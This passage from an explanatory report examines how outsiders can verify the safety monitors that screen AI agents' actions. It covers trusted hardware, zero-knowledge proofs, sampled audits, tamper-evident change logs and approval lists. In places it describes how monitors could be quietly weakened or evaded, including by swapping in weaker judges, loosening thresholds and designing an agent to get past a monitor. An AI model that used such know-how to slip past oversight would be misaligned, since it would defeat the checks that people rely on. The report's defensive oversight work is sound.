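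In the prototype, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the gap came from running the TEE on a general-purpose processor, where the same work cost $2.61 even without protection. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, reading 1,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take one machine nearly two weeks and cost about $116. That is affordable for an occasional test but far too slow for a monitor that reads every action. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as five times the ordinary cost.

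They also suggest running the test on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one product could then leak the model or the test.

### Mathematical proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it. For a monitor, the developer would publish a commitment to the judge model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For each transcript, the developer would then prove that applying these weights to it produced the reported score.

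To prove that the declared monitor ran, the developer's software rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations and shows that it has values satisfying all of them. Random challenges test those values, and a false claim will almost certainly fail. Anyone can verify the finished proof, usually within seconds, without trusting a chip maker.

Producing the proof takes most of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens once. That many tokens would be enough for a monitor to read a short transcript and answer "allow" or "deny". A company whose agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day would need more than nine graphics processors running around the clock to produce a proof for every call. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of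 the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

Proof generation may be speeding up quickly. In August 2026, the company Attestable reported proofs at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a 2,048-token transcript would take about 40 seconds. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the system was limited to about 16,000 tokens at a time, which is too short for many agents' transcripts. The company had also not named its proof system, which outsiders would need to examine before relying on its proofs.

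A developer could avoid most of the proving work by committing to every verdict and proving only a sample. It would publish a commitment to each transcript and score as the monitor runs, and an auditor would later pick, say, 20 verdicts at random for it to prove. The developer could not replace those records, because the replacements would not match the commitments. If it had used a weaker judge for 10% of verdicts, the auditor would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. Xia and colleagues describe committing first and proving later as an open research problem, partly because somebody must decide how much data to store.

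Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust hardware but do not close the other gaps. They can show that the developer used the judge it committed to, but not that the judge is good. Xia and colleagues warn that a developer can choose weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid.

### A public record of changed settings

Outsiders cannot see most changes to a monitor. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies they studied flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. They propose a remedy that includes a duty to log changes to classifiers, instructions and tool access within a fixed time. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes that each agent publish a signed policy before it starts work, with a hash of the policy in a public record.

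Such a record works only if its owner can't rewrite it without being detected. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an owner who rewrites the whole log can repair the chain, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept a copy of an earlier hash. The shop could email its customers the latest hash every night.

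Website security already relies on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) notes that it protects billions of certificates. Its logs combine hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log, so checking an entry takes little data. One such design needs about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

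Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* combines a log with attestation. Apple records a hash of every version of the software on its AI servers and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a version in the log, so Apple has to log a software change before using it. Apple makes the chips and runs the servers, but it has an unaffiliated observer watch its hardware checks.

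A log like this would show drift in a monitor, because an engineer who loosened the threshold 31 times would leave 31 entries. It would also show neglect like TD Bank's, which would appear as years without any entry.

A developer should log separate hashes for the judge model, its instructions, the threshold and the rules that exempt activity from monitoring. A single hash for the whole system would be much less useful. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the identifier OpenAI returned for the system's configuration. OpenAI returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, even for names of fixed, dated versions. If routine server updates changed a monitor's hash this often, a change that loosened the threshold would be easy to miss.

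A hash shows that a setting changed but not in which direction. If the developer wants to keep the threshold secret, it has to add a random string to the threshold before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash every value from 0 to 100 until one matched. An assessor could later ask for the string and the old settings and check them against the log.

### Who approves the monitor

All these methods compare what ran with some reference. If the developer chooses the reference, a proof shows only that the developer ran the monitor it wanted, so someone else has to decide which monitors are acceptable.

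Jin and colleagues would leave it to the research community to identify the best public monitors through shared tests and attempts to defeat them. They reason that most users will never read a monitor's code. This seems a sensible start, but a loose community has nobody responsible for withdrawing approval from outdated monitors, and companies that sell monitors would probably help judge them.

A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could maintain a formal list instead. Each entry would need the hashes of the monitor's code and judge model, a minimum catch rate on a secret test, the activity the monitor must cover, and the loosest settings allowed. Setting limits instead of exact values would let a developer tighten the monitor's threshold without new approval. Users' software could check proofs against the list automatically and reject new proofs from any monitor whose entry had been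 removed. For an AI laboratory's internal agents, embedded assessors could approve the monitor and check who has physical access to the machines.

An approved monitor can be kept secret. Its vendor could load the judge's instructions into the TEE encrypted, as the auditor does with the test in an attestable audit, so that the developer running the agent could not read them. The developer could still learn something from which actions the monitor blocked, but it would be harder to design an agent to get past the monitor. Customers could not inspect the instructions either, so they would have to rely on whoever approved them.
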